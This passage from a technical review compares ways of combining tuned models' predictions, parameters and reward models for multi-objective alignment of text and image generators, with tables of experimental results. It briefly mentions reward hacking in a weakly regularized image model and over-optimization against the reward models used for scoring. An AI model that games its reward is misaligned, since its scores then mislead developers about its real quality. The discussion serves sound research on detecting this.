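The errors are differences between the adjusted and retrained models' average scores, as a percentage of the retrained models' mean score. They are small, but the retrained models' scores also differ very little from one another. The next table shows the PickScores of the model tuned at β = 2,000 when it is adjusted to match the others. Without adjustment, it scored 0.2313.

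| Target β | λ | Retrained model | Adjusted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 4 | 0.2273 | 0.2243 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 0.2314 | 0.2296 |
| 5,000 | 0.4 | 0.2311 | 0.2312 |
| 8,000 | 0.25 | 0.2312 | 0.2309 |
| 10,000 | 0.2 | 0.2308 | 0.2305 |

For the three larger strengths, the adjusted model's score differs from the retrained model's by 0.0002 on average. The unchanged model's score, 0.2313, would have been off by 0.0003. On CLIP, the unchanged model does about as well as the adjusted one, and on HPS v2 the adjustment roughly halves the error. These cases are a weak test of the method's accuracy because retraining hardly changed the scores.

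The model tuned at β = 500 is a better test, because it scored clearly worse than the rest and its images showed signs of reward hacking. Matching the other five models required raising its PickScore by 0.0035 to 0.0041. The largest error in any of the 15 cases with λ below 1 was 0.0011, so the adjustment closed at least two thirds of the gap each time. This is good evidence that interpolation can undo much of the effect of too weak a penalty.

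Extrapolation was less reliable and mostly underestimated how well the retrained models did. For λ above 1, the adjusted models' PickScores were on average 0.0046 lower than those of the retrained models. In the table, the adjusted model correctly predicts a drop at β = 500, but it also predicts one at β = 1,000, where the retrained model did as well as any other. A developer who relied on it would wrongly reject that strength. For the chat model Qwen2.5-7B, extrapolation instead made the weaker penalty look better than it was after retraining.

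#### Comparing the images themselves

Manujith and colleagues warn that an adjusted model's image can look different from the retrained model's even when their scores closely match. They therefore also used the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the overall statistics of two sets of images. Using 1,000 prompts, they measured the FID between images from the model tuned at β = 2,000 and images from three models with too weak a penalty, before and after adjustment.

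| β of the starting model | λ | FID before adjustment | FID after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.125 | 72.98 | 50.71 |
| 500 | 0.25 | 61.61 | 47.13 |
| 750 | 0.375 | 50.04 | 48.43 |

The adjustment helped most where the penalty had been weakest. All three remaining distances are similar, at 47 to 51, which suggests that much of the remaining distance is sampling noise. Even two sets of images from the same model have an FID above zero, especially with as few as 1,000 images each. The paper doesn't report the FID between two sets of images from the model tuned at β = 2,000, which would have shown how much of the distance is noise.

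### Other evidence, and what remains untested

*Diffusion Blend* (2025), from a separate group, reached a similar conclusion with its own method for image generators. It shows images from adjusted models next to images from models retrained at six KL settings, for both training prompts and new ones, and describes their quality as similar. The images support the general idea, but they don't show how large the typical error is. The small test by Jin and colleagues, described earlier, matched the theory closely, but its model output only a single number.

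For text, no independent team appears to have repeated Liu and colleagues' comparison with models retrained at several strengths. The closest test is the pair of Qwen runs above, in which the adjusted and retrained models gave different results. One pair at one value of λ doesn't show how often this happens.

The systematic text comparisons only cover models with up to 770 million parameters. At around 7 billion, the only tests are the Qwen runs and one chat model that Liu and colleagues retrained at a single other strength. Nobody has published such a test for models with hundreds of billions of parameters, or for reasoning models that write thousands of tokens before answering. Larger models might fit their optimum more closely, which would bring the adjusted model closer to a retrained one. But errors from mixing token by token can accumulate more in longer texts, and the summaries in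 these experiments were short.

All the judges were automatic. PaLM 2, Qwen2.5-72B and the image scorers may share biases that people don't have, such as toward a certain style, and a stronger alignment setting could exploit these. Human raters might also notice differences between an adjusted and a retrained model that an automatic judge misses. A fair test would first measure how much two models retrained at the same β differ, since Ziegler and colleagues found that changing the random seed can give noticeably different models, but none of these experiments did so.

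For text models, a more direct test would take fairly little compute once the retrained model exists. Both the mixture and the retrained model give a probability for every possible next token, so researchers could run both on the same texts and calculate the KL divergence between their predictions. This would need no judge, and it would show at which tokens and values of λ the two begin to differ.

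## Is mixing predictions better than averaging parameters or retraining?

A developer with several objectives can mix the predictions of tuned models, average their parameters, retrain on the weighted reward, or train one model to follow weights given in its prompt. Mixing gives the exact optimum under ideal conditions, which averaging doesn't guarantee. But averaging often comes close, and it produces a single model that takes no more compute to run than one of the tuned models.

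### What each alternative requires

MORLHF and MODPO, the two retraining methods introduced earlier, both need a training run for each set of weights. MORLHF also needs a reward model for each objective, while MODPO uses tuned models instead. Suppose that people have compared responses for objective 1, and that a model π₂ tuned for objective 2 already exists. The model the developer wants, π, should be optimal for w₁r₁ + w₂r₂, so this sum equals β · log(π/π_ref) plus a constant. Replacing r₂ with β · log(π₂/π_ref) and solving for r₁ gives

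r₁ = (β · log(π/π_ref) − w₂ · β · log(π₂/π_ref)) / w₁ + constant

MODPO puts this expression into the Bradley–Terry formula and adjusts π until it fits the recorded choices, as DPO does for one objective.

Parameter merging moves the choice of weights to after training. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, tuned one model for each reward, all from the same starting parameters, and averaged the results:

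θ = Σ c_i · θ_i

Here θ_i is the full list of parameters of model i, and the coefficients c_i sum to one. The simplest choice is to set each c_i to the objective weight w_i, but a developer can also try many sets of coefficients and keep the one that scores best on sample prompts. Personalized soups, another method from 2023, averages parameters in the same way.

Rewards-in-Context and similar methods train a single model on prompts that include reward values, so that a user can ask for a different balance of rewards in the prompt. *Merge and Guide* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) objects that language models handle small numerical differences in prompts poorly. Such a model might hardly distinguish a weight of 0.6 from one of 0.7.

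| Method | Models to train and store | Models to run | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MORLHF | one for each set of weights | one | reward models |
| MODPO | one for each set of weights | one | human choices, and tuned models for the other objectives |
| Rewarded and personalized soups | one for each objective | one | same architecture and starting parameters |
| MOD | one for each objective | one for each objective | same tokenizer |
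| Rewards-in-Context | one | one | reward models, and weights in the prompt |

In Shi and colleagues' experiments, one PPO run took 18 hours. MORLHF would take about 200 hours to cover the 11 combinations of two weights in steps of 0.1, while parameter merging and MOD each need two runs, or 36 hours.

### Why averaging parameters often works

For small changes, averaging parameters and mixing predictions are nearly the same operation. Let Δ_i be the change that tuning made to the reference model's parameters. If Δ_i is small, the logits change almost in proportion to it, so h_i ≈ h_ref + G · Δ_i, where G contains the derivatives of the logits with respect to the parameters. The averaged model's parameters differ from the reference by Σ c_i · Δ_i, and its logits are therefore

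h_ref + Σ c_i · G · Δ_i ≈ Σ c_i · h_i

This is MOD's formula, so merging approximates MOD's result while running only one model. The two results are identical if tuning changed only a linear final layer. Otherwise, the error grows roughly with the square of the parameter changes.

Pretraining helps parameter averaging because tuning moves the parameters only a short distance from a good starting point. Rame and colleagues note that averaging fails for networks trained from scratch. For tuned models, they expect the averaged model to score at least as high on every reward as the weighted average of the scores of the models being combined. This property is called linear mode connectivity.

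Rame and colleagues tested parameter averaging on LLaMA-7B, which they had tuned with PPO on pairs of reward models. For summaries, one reward model measured completeness and the other factuality. The averaged models did better than the weighted average of the two original models' rewards and came close to models retrained on weighted rewards. To compare the frontiers, the researchers measured the area between each frontier and an ideal point, so smaller is better. Averaging was slightly worse than retraining on news articles (0.367 versus 0.340) and slightly better on Reddit posts (1.176 versus 1.186). It required two training runs, while retraining required one for each set of weights.

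### A case that averaging can't solve

Shi and colleagues prove that sometimes no weighted average of the tuned models' parameters gives the best model for a weighted reward. Their example has three possible responses, a reference model that gives them equal probabilities, and three rewards. Each reward is 1 for a different response and 0 for the other two, and β is 1.

In this tiny network, the logit for each response is the product of two parameters. In the model tuned for reward 1, both parameters for response 1 are 1 and all the others are 0, so the logits are 1, 0 and 0. The other two models follow the same pattern. Averaging the three models' parameters with weights c_i makes both parameters for response i equal to c_i, so its logit is c_i².

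Now suppose the objective weights are 0, 1/3 and 2/3. The optimal logits are 0, 1/3 and 2/3, or the same numbers plus a constant. The second and third coefficients would have to be at least √(1/3) ≈ 0.58 and √(2/3) ≈ 0.82, which sum to more than 1, so no average of the three models is optimal. MOD adds the logits themselves and gets exactly 0, 1/3 and 2/3.

| Model | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Weighted reward minus penalty |
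|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Averaged parameters, c_i = w_i | 0.272 | 0.304 | 0.424 | 0.365 |
| MOD | 0.230 | 0.321 | 0.448 | 0.370 |

Averaging parameters still achieves 87% of the possible improvement over the reference model. The theorem shows that averaging has no general guarantee, but it doesn't show that the loss is large. For the KL divergence and most of the other penalties discussed earlier, it shows only that averaging falls short for some network and some rewards.

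Shi and colleagues also built a case where merging clearly does worse. A transformer's attention layers use the product of two matrices, Q and K, so reversing the signs of both doesn't change the output. They tuned one T5-Large model for relevance and another for factuality, and merging did about as well as MOD. Then they reversed the signs of Q and K in the last two layers of one model. MOD's results stayed the same because it uses only the models' predictions, but merging did noticeably worse because it averaged matrices with opposite signs. Tuning from a shared starting point is very unlikely to reverse signs like this, so the test mainly shows why merging needs models with a common origin.

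### MOD on summaries and assistants

Shi and colleagues compared the methods on language models with 7 billion parameters. In their first experiment, they fine-tuned LLaMA-2 to summarize Reddit posts, then used PPO to tune one copy for summary quality and another for faithfulness to the post. They tested 11 sets of objective weights on 2,000 prompts. MOD's frontier was mostly above those of rewarded soups and MORLHF.

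MOD did better than retraining, which is surprising because retraining optimizes the weighted reward directly. The PPO runs were short, at 100 batches each, and may have stopped before reaching their optima. MOD may also have moved further from the reference model. Shi and colleagues scored the responses with the same reward models they had used for tuning, so over-optimization would raise the scores without improving the responses.

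The second experiment used three copies of a LLaMA-2 assistant, one tuned for helpfulness, one for harmlessness and one for humor. MOD clearly beat rewarded soups for each pair of objectives, but it fell behind MORLHF when balancing harmlessness against humor. With all three objectives weighted equally, MOD scored 0.44, which is 12.8% higher than the 0.39 for rewarded soups.

| Model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Humor | Equal-weight score |
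|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned for helpfulness | 1.91 | −1.15 | −0.44 | 0.11 |
| Tuned for harmlessness | −0.83 | 1.62 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Tuned for humor | −0.11 | 0.45 | 1.64 | 0.66 |
| MOD | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Rewarded soups | 0.49 | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.39 |

The model tuned only for harmlessness and the one tuned only for humor both score higher than MOD when the objectives are weighted equally. Picking one of the three models at random for each prompt would score 0.41 on average, which is better than merging and almost as good as MOD. Linear mode connectivity also does not hold here, since the merged model's harmlessness and humor scores are below the three models' averages of 0.31 and 0.60.

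At least one of the original models again has a higher weighted score than either combination at all ten sets of weights that Shi and colleagues report for three objectives. This is consistent with MOD's formula, which maximizes the weighted reward minus a penalty. When objectives conflict, the changes from tuning partly cancel, so the mixture stays closer to the reference model than the original models do, as in the earlier example with three responses. A developer who wants a higher score could lower the regularization strength by using exponents that sum to more than 1.

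MOD beat merging at seven of the ten sets of weights. The three sets where it lost all had a weight of at least 0.4 on helpfulness. At every setting, merging gave higher helpfulness, while MOD gave higher harmlessness and humor. The two methods therefore balance the objectives differently when given the same weights, so some of the difference in score may disappear if the developer chooses the averaging coefficients by testing them on sample prompts.

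### Safety tuning and negative weights

In the third experiment, Shi and colleagues tuned Alpaca-7B on two sets of human choices, one about which response was better and one about which was safer. They repeated this with four penalties: the reverse KL divergence, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, and α-divergences with α at 0.3 and 0.5. With each penalty, MOD generally did better than merging. MODPO, which works only with the KL divergence, did slightly better than MOD but needed a training run for each set of objective weights.

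The test covered only 200 prompts, and the published code uses the reverse KL formula for the Jensen–Shannon models to avoid numerical problems. Their results therefore show that a simple sum of logits can work with the Jensen–Shannon penalty, but they don't test the formula derived for that penalty.

The same models provide the scores for negative weights.

| Weights (helpfulness, harmlessness) | 1, 0 | 2, −1 | 3, −2 | 4, −3 | 5, −4 |
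|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness score | 7.28 | 7.45 | 8.59 | 8.68 | 7.49 |
| Harmlessness score | −8.26 | −11.96 | −13.47 | −13.78 | −14.88 |

More than half of the total drop in harmlessness happens in the first step. Helpfulness rises until the weights reach 4 and −3, then falls back almost to where it started. Rewarded soups stopped producing meaningful text once the harmlessness weight reached −2. Merging relies on an approximation that holds only for small parameter changes, and a coefficient of 5 makes those changes large. MOD, which multiplies logits instead of parameters, still gave meaningful responses.

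### Three Tülu models

MOD's clearest advantage is that it can combine models of different sizes, which have no matching parameters to average. Shi and colleagues combined three published models from the Tülu family: a 7-billion-parameter coding model and two 13-billion-parameter models, one tuned for safety (HH) and the other for general response quality (Ultra). The mixture weights below are listed in the order coding, HH, Ultra. BBH measures reasoning, GSM school mathematics, Toxigen toxic output (lower is better), and Codex coding.

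| Model or weights | Codex | GSM | BBH | Toxigen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding model, 7B | 41.68 | 33 | 49.1 | 5 |
| HH, 13B | 26.2 | 45.5 | 48.3 | 0 |
| Ultra, 13B | 27.4 | 49.5 | 49.4 | 1.1 |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.34 | 21.95 | 48.5 | 55.74 | 0.01 |
| 0.57, 0.10, 0.33 | 35.37 | 49 | 55 | 0.63 |
| 0.75, 0.10, 0.15 | 45.12 | 44 | 52.96 | 0.58 |

According to the paper's abstract, the best combination reduced toxicity to nearly zero and improved the other three scores by 7.9% to 33.3%. These figures compare the last row with the coding model alone. GSM rose 33.3%, from 33 to 44, but both larger models scored above 44 on their own, and Ultra scored 49.5. The HH model had already reached zero on Toxigen. Compared with the best single model for each test, the last row is about 7% better on reasoning and 8% better on coding, but worse on GSM and Toxigen.

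The coding gain is also small. The mixtures' scores are consistent with a test of 164 problems. If so, the difference between 41.68 and 45.12 is about six problems, which could easily be due to chance.

With equal weights, the mixture scored 21.95 on coding, lower than any of the three models alone. It solved only about seven fewer problems than the HH model, but far fewer than the coding model. The two general models had two thirds of the weight, and one wrong token in the mixture's output can make a whole program fail. In a separate test, an equal mixture of only the coding and HH models scored 36.59 on coding.

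Mixing predictions showed a clear benefit only on reasoning, where all three mixtures scored 3.6 to 6.3 points higher on BBH than any single model. The theory doesn't predict this gain, because the models have different reference models. The models may make different mistakes, so that combining them cancels some of the errors.

### Image generators

*Step-level Denoising-time Diffusion Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, from April 2026, extends this comparison to images. It uses the same sampling procedure as Manujith and colleagues, multiplying Gaussian distributions at each step, but justifies it with a new objective. This objective scores each possible next step by the average reward the image would get if the pretrained model finished it. Averages are linear, so the score for a weighted sum of rewards is the weighted sum of their separate scores, and multiplying the distributions is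 exactly optimal for this objective. In practice, however, the mixture, not the pretrained model, finishes the image, so the result need not be optimal for the final image's reward.

The experiment used two versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5, one tuned for matching the prompt and the other for visual appeal. The prompts asked for unusual colors, such as a purple dog. Each cell below gives the score for matching the prompt, then the score for appeal. The untuned model scored 0.22 and −0.15.

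| Weight on matching the prompt | Mixed predictions | Averaged parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.40, 0.52 | 0.24, 0.37 |
| 0.5 | 0.61, 0.26 | 0.38, 0.04 |
| 0.8 | 0.65, 0.02 | 0.65, −0.12 |

Mixing did at least as well as parameter averaging on every score, with the largest advantage at equal weights, but it took twice as long per image. The setup may have favored mixing because the two models used different noise variances, which the mixing formula takes into account and parameter averaging does not.

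### Comparing mixtures with retrained models

Unlike these experiments, *PoEM* (Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba, 2026) tests whether a mixture behaves like a model retrained on the weighted reward. The researchers measured the KL divergence between the two and trained a second model with a different random seed for comparison. They used Qwen3-0.6B for most tests and trained with PPO, DPO or GRPO, a relative of PPO that compares each response with others to the same prompt.

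For rewards from reward models, the mixtures achieved 78% to 108% of retraining's gain in reward. For rewards computed by simple rules, such as readability or variety of vocabulary, the plain mixtures fell short, especially when they combined many rewards. This happened because training rescaled each reward. If 16 unrelated rewards each have a standard deviation of 1, their average has a standard deviation of only 0.25. Training on this average scales it back up, but a plain mixture does not. Hamidieh and colleagues corrected for this by multiplying the mixture's total change by a number that is estimated from the tuned models and works like λ in DeRa. The typical mixture then achieved 83% to 100% of the gain, and its error was close to the difference between two retraining runs.

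For models trained with PPO and GRPO, the mixture's predictions were closer than the reference model's to those of the retrained model for all 43 combined rewards. For DPO, this was true in only 13 of 32 cases, even though the rewards matched after rescaling. DPO learns from a fixed set of responses, which may leave the probabilities of other responses poorly determined. The DPO result resembles Liu and colleagues' earlier finding that models with similar win rates can have different probabilities.

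In separate tests of the balance between objectives, models were tuned on mathematics problems with rewards for correct answers and for response length. The mixtures' accuracy was within 1.3 percentage points of the retrained models', and their average response length was within 15 tokens. The best single model could differ from the retrained models by 10 points or 88 tokens.

Mixing can sometimes imitate training on a new reward. The procedure scores a sample of responses with the new reward, then finds the weights that best reproduce those scores from the existing models' values of log(π_i/π_ref). Coverage, which is how well these weights fit other responses, indicates whether the mixture is likely to work. Hamidieh and colleagues tested this on 50 rewards left out of the mixture. Of the 23 mixtures with high coverage, 3 achieved less than half of retraining's gain and were also no closer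 to the retrained model than the reference model was. Of the 27 with low coverage, 15 fell short in both ways.

The models' parameter changes also pointed in nearly unrelated directions, although their effects on the predictions overlapped considerably. So the distance between two models' parameters can be a poor guide to how similarly they behave. These were small models, however, and it isn't known whether mixing the predictions of large ones matches retraining as closely.

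### Training models that combine better

Recent work on merging has focused more on how to train models than on how to average them. In *Merge and Guide*, Xie and colleagues criticize rewarded soups for tuning each model on one objective without considering the others. They instead tune models with several objectives in mind and then merge them. They also criticize MOD because it depends on the quality of every tuned model and keeps all of them in memory.

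*Mixture-Trained Merging for Unified Multi-Objective Models* (2026) applies a similar approach to supervised fine-tuning. Merging models that had each learned only their own task often caused sharp trade-offs, and models meant to answer both with and without long reasoning could collapse into a single mode. The paper instead trains each model on a mixture of all the data, with extra weight on its own task. In tests with Qwen3-4B and OLMo-7B, the merged models had the best average performance and stayed close to the specialists on every task. Shared data keeps the models' parameters closer together, and averaging works best when they are close. The method is untested on models tuned with reinforcement learning. For those, *MAVIS* (2025) cites a 2024 extension of rewarded soups that randomizes conditions during training and produces models that are better on some objectives and no worse on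 any.

MOD can also combine models that were each tuned on several objectives, but the exponents then generally differ from the desired reward weights. Suppose model A was tuned with weights of 0.75 and 0.25 on two rewards, and model B with 0.25 and 0.75. Exponents of 0.5 and 0.5 still weight the rewards equally. But putting all the weight on the first reward requires exponents of 1.5 for A and −0.5 for B, because 1.5 · 0.75 − 0.5 · 0.25 = 1 and 1.5 · 0.25 − 0.5 · 0.75 = 0. Balanced settings are then closer to the trained models, while the most one-sided settings require extrapolation.

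## What if there is a reward model for each objective but no tuned model?

Tuning a large model once for each objective may cost too much. If a reward exists for each objective, the rewards can guide the large model while it generates text, and its parameters stay frozen. At each step, the software multiplies the frozen model's probability for each token v by a factor that grows with the token's rewards, then rescales:

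π(v) = π_base(v) · exp(Σ w_j · q_j(v) / β) / C

Here q_j(v) is the reward that objective j gives to v after the text so far.

This is the same target as MOD's, where the token reward q_j(v) is β · log(π_j(v)/π_ref(v)). Substituting it gives

π(v) = π_base(v) · Π (π_j(v) / π_ref(v))^w_j / C

If the frozen model is the reference model and the weights sum to one, this is MOD's formula. The ratios can also come from other models with the same tokenizer, even much smaller ones.

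In the wasps' nest example with equal weights, the two tuned models together multiply the reference model's probabilities for "spray", "wait" and "call" by 0.37, 0.82 and 0.79. The reference probabilities are 0.30, 0.50 and 0.20, so rescaling the products gives MOD's result of 0.162, 0.605 and 0.233. If a larger frozen model had probabilities of 0.40, 0.40 and 0.20, the same factors would give 0.231, 0.519 and 0.250 after rescaling.

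### Why a reward for a whole response can't score a prefix

Ordinary reward models are trained on finished responses. Suppose the frozen model starts half its answers about the wasps' nest with "Never" and half with "First". Half of the "Never" answers continue with a useful warning and have a reward of 2, while the other half are bare refusals with a reward of 0. Every "First" answer has a reward of 1. A reward model given only the word "Never" scores it as if it were a complete, useless answer.

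The right score for a prefix depends on how the text may continue. Let V(s) be the average of exp(r/β) over all the ways the frozen model might complete the text s. Under the closed form, the responses that begin with s have a total probability proportional to π_base(s) · V(s). The optimal probability of the next token is therefore π_base(v) · V(s+v) / V(s), and the token's reward should be

q(v) = β · log V(s+v) − β · log V(s)

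At β = 1, V is (e² + e⁰)/2 ≈ 4.19 after "Never" and e ≈ 2.72 after "First". The optimum starts 61% of its answers with "Never".

*UniARM* (Xie, Ban and colleagues, 2026) points out drawbacks in the ways developers have tried to get around the problem. Scoring the fragment anyway gives inaccurate rewards, completing every candidate before scoring it takes much more computation, and training a separate model to predict V complicates training.

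### Rewards that are log-probabilities

GenARM, which Xu and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses an autoregressive reward model, or ARM. This is a language model whose log-probabilities serve as rewards, so a response's reward is a sum over its tokens:

r(x,y) = Σ log π_θ(y_t | x, y₁, …, y_t−1)

An ARM learns from pairs of complete responses in which one is preferred. Training fits the Bradley–Terry formula to the difference between the two responses' total log-probabilities, much like DPO without the reference model. Although the preferences are between whole responses, a token such as "Never" becomes more probable if it tends to lead to good responses, as in ordinary preference tuning.

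GenARM trains one ARM for each objective and multiplies their predictions into those of the frozen model:

π(v) = π_base(v) · Π π_θj(v)^(w_j/β) / C

Even with perfect ARMs, this is an approximation, because it mixes the models one token at a time, as DeRa and MOD do.

The formula also doesn't divide by a reference model. An ARM usually starts as an ordinary language model, so its log-probabilities partly measure how natural a token is. If the ARM were still a copy of the frozen model after training, guidance at β = 1 would square the frozen model's probabilities and renormalize them, turning 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 into 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. This has the same effect as halving the temperature and doesn't reflect anyone's preferences. With log-ratios, an untrained reward model would leave the probabilities unchanged.

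### One reward model for all weights

With GenARM, the number of reward models grows with the number of objectives. PARM, from Lin and colleagues (2025), instead trains a single ARM that takes the objective weights as an input. It uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves a network's large matrices unchanged and adds products of much smaller ones. All objectives share some of these additions. The rest include a small matrix for each objective, and PARM takes a weighted average of these matrices using the objective weights. The guidance formula then has a single factor, π_θ(v)^(1/β), from an ARM set to the user's weights.

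Xie and colleagues argue that PARM's separate matrices let the features of different objectives get mixed up. Their method, UniARM, shares all its parameters across objectives. It turns a description of each objective into a vector and averages the vectors using the objective weights. It then calculates a scale γ and a shift η from this average and changes the network's shared features h to (1 + γ) · h + η. Training uses randomly drawn weights and combines a loss for each objective with a loss for the overall preference that those weights imply.

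The main test used Alpaca-7B as the frozen model and as the starting point for every ARM. The data came from PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of answers to questions with separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. The test used 8,000 examples for training and 1,500 for testing. Two published reward models scored the responses at 11 settings of the weights. In the table, hypervolume is the area between a method's frontier and a fixed poor outcome, so larger is better. The mean inner product (MIP) is the weighted reward, averaged over the settings. The last two columns show the results when the same 7B ARMs guided a frozen Alpaca-65B.

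| Method | Hypervolume, 7B | MIP, 7B | Hypervolume, 65B | MIP, 65B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded soups | 68.54 | 1.61 | not run | not run |
| MOD | 88.73 | 2.36 | not run | not run |
| GenARM | 97.68 | 1.78 | 111.72 | 1.99 |
| PARM | 108.95 | 2.75 | 120.85 | 3.52 |
| UniARM | 129.16 | 3.58 | 131.81 | 3.76 |

UniARM's hypervolume at 7B is 18.5% higher than PARM's. When UniARM was trained without the loss for the overall preference, its hypervolume was 123.53, so most of the gain comes from the new architecture.

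The comparison with MOD and rewarded soups is reasonable at 7B, where every method started from the same model and was given the same objective weights. However, neither measure includes the KL penalty, so a method that moves further from the frozen model can score higher without offering a better compromise. Reward models also labeled UniARM's training data and scored the results, so the scores can't be used to detect over-optimization.

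At 65B, Xie and colleagues left out MOD and rewarded soups because tuning several models of that size would cost too much. Their summary chart gives both methods a score of 0 for the tests they were left out of. ARMs avoid that tuning cost, which is a real advantage. But Xie and colleagues could still have used MOD's two tuned 7B models to guide the 65B model, by adding the smaller models' log-ratios to its logits. That would have been the closest comparison.

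A second test had three objectives: helpfulness, harmlessness and humor. The ARMs were trained from Tülu-2-7B on 10,000 HH-RLHF dialogues and guided a frozen Tülu-2-13B. UniARM reached a hypervolume of 125.62, compared with 119.16 for PARM and 97.37 for GenARM. With β = 0.1, the small reward model has an exponent of 10 and the larger frozen model an exponent of 1. The small model therefore largely determines the output, so the result is weak evidence that a small reward model can steer a stronger model while keeping the stronger model's abilities.

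### Objectives that bid against each other

*Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) objects that adding up weighted rewards can ignore conflicts between the objectives. Its method, CAGE, borrows a model from economics in which several parties each pay the same agent to try to influence what it does. In CAGE, the objectives are the paying parties and the frozen model is the agent.

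At each step, objective j offers a payment y_j(v) for each of the 50 most probable tokens. The payment can't be negative or exceed w_j · q_j(v), which is what the token is worth to that objective. The rewards are the log-ratios log(π_θj/π_base), which can be negative, so this requires adding a constant to them first. The frozen model responds to the total payment as in the usual closed form, with τ as the regularization strength:

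π(v) = π_base(v) · exp(Σ y_j(v)/τ) / C

Objective j's payoff is what it gains minus what it pays, averaged over the tokens the model might choose:

Σ π(v) · (w_j · q_j(v) − y_j(v))

The software finds the best payments for one objective at a time, holding the other objectives' payments fixed, and repeats this until the payments stop changing. Chen and colleagues prove that the resulting distribution is unique.

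The outcome is closer to a weighted sum than the description suggests. Setting the derivative of the payoff to zero shows that an objective keeps the same amount, k_j, on every token it pays for, and pays nothing for tokens worth less than that:

y_j(v) = max(0, w_j · q_j(v) − k_j)

Suppose k_j is 0.4 and three tokens have weighted rewards of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 for the objective. The objective then contributes 0.5, 0.1 and 0 for these tokens. The first two contributions differ by 0.4, just as the weighted rewards do, so the objective separates these tokens as much as it would in a plain sum. It contributes 0 for every token below the threshold, however bad the token is. The game therefore limits how much one objective can count against a token. In MOD, by contrast, a probability near zero from one model can almost rule a token out.

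For the main experiment, Chen and colleagues also used Alpaca-7B and PKU-SafeRLHF, with 1,000 test prompts. CAGE reused the reward models trained for GenARM.

| Method | Hypervolume, 7B | MIP, 7B | Hypervolume, 65B | MIP, 65B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOD | 114.05 | 0.513 | not run | not run |
| GenARM | 110.66 | 0.506 | 262.23 | 0.722 |
| PARM | 102.64 | 0.502 | 221.96 | 0.657 |
| CAGE | 261.26 | 0.795 | 356.32 | 0.828 |

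The hypervolumes can't be compared directly with UniARM's, because they depend on the chosen poor outcome and on the settings tested. But the ranking of the three older methods is the reverse of the one in the UniARM experiment, with MOD the best here and PARM the worst. Both experiments used the same base model and dataset, so the ranking apparently depends on how each team trained and ran the methods it was comparing against.

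CAGE's large lead may also come partly from stronger guidance. It ran at τ = 0.1, which multiplies the log-ratios of tokens above the thresholds by 10. GenARM added its reward models' logits to the frozen model's, with weights summing to one. Because those reward models started as copies of the frozen model, the sum is twice the frozen model's log-probabilities plus the weighted log-ratios. All the methods used greedy decoding, under which doubling those log-probabilities has the same effect as halving the log-ratios. Differences in log-ratio between tokens above the thresholds therefore counted 20 times as much in CAGE as in GenARM.

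MOD's models had also stayed closer to their starting point, because they were trained with DPO at β = 0.1, while the reward models used β = 0.01. When Chen and colleagues weakened CAGE's guidance by raising τ from 0.2 to 0.3 and then 0.4, its hypervolume fell from 271 to 240 and then 219. They didn't test a plain weighted sum of the same log-ratios at τ = 0.1, which would have shown how much the game itself contributes.

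In a test with three objectives, CAGE's lead over GenARM nearly disappeared. Reward models based on TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters) guided LLaMA-2-7B-Chat on 200 prompts at 31 weight settings. CAGE had a hypervolume of 7.26 and an MIP of 0.723, compared with 7.17 and 0.684 for GenARM. CAGE did clearly better than GenARM when the weights were split between helpfulness and humor, and worse when they were split between harmlessness and humor.

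### Scoring whole candidates

The methods so far adjust the probability of every token. Karmakar, Parvatikar and colleagues (2026), in *Swiss-Knife*, instead generate several short continuations and choose among them. The scorers are LoRA adapters, one for each objective, which a developer can swap without changing the frozen model. Each step works as follows:

1. A small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, writes seven candidate continuations.
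2. Adapters tuned with DPO for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness score each candidate. The score is the average log-ratio per token between Qwen2.5-7B with the adapter and without it, multiplied by 0.1.
3. The software normalizes each adapter's scores across the seven candidates, by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. It then adds them up using the objective weights.
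4. The candidates meet in pairs over five rounds, as in a chess tournament. Half of each comparison depends on the combined scores and half on how probable the small model found the text. Scores that the adapters are less certain about count for less.
5. The software draws one candidate at random, favoring those with high scores and tournament ratings, and continues from there.

#### Why the scores need normalizing

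Normalization matters because DPO does not give the adapters' scores a common scale. Across candidates for the same step, the typical standard deviation was 0.0050 for harmlessness and 0.0008 for honesty. If two candidates differ by one standard deviation on each objective, and the user gives honesty a weight of 0.8 and harmlessness 0.2, harmlessness still affects the unnormalized weighted score more than honesty does (0.0010 versus 0.00064).

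| Candidate | Harmlessness | Honesty | Weighted sum, raw | Weighted sum, normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0100 | 0 | 0.00200 | −0.6 |
| B | 0 | 0.0016 | 0.00128 | 0.6 |

With raw scores, the more harmless candidate wins, although the user cares four times as much about honesty. The more honest candidate, B, would win only if honesty's weight were above 0.86. After normalization, each adapter scores one candidate 1 and the other −1, so the outcome depends only on the weights, and B wins.

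Normalization rescales the weights so that each objective's influence better matches the weight a user enters. Because it only rescales them, it doesn't make new compromises possible. But normalizing within a small batch exaggerates trivial differences. If B's honesty score were only 0.00001 higher than the other candidate's, the two would still get 1 and −1. Estimating each objective's spread from a larger sample, as described earlier for MOD, would avoid this.

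Karmakar and colleagues tested the effect by turning normalization off for 60 prompts at seven weight settings. Average quality fell from 0.792 to 0.596 and honesty from 0.660 to 0.414, while safety hardly changed. This fits the raw spreads, which gave harmlessness the most influence and honesty the least. But the test also removed the normalization that balances the adapters' scores against the tournament ratings. The ratings then outweighed the scores by a factor of about 500, so the size of the drop doesn't show how much the mismatch between objectives matters.

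#### The comparison with other methods

The main test used 120 prompts from HH-RLHF and TruthfulQA at the same seven settings. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct judged the responses. The balanced score is the harmonic mean of quality, safety and honesty, which is low if any of the three is low.

| Method | Quality | Safety | Honesty | Balanced score | Hypervolume |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss-Knife | 0.800 | 0.964 | 0.677 | 0.797 | 0.580 |
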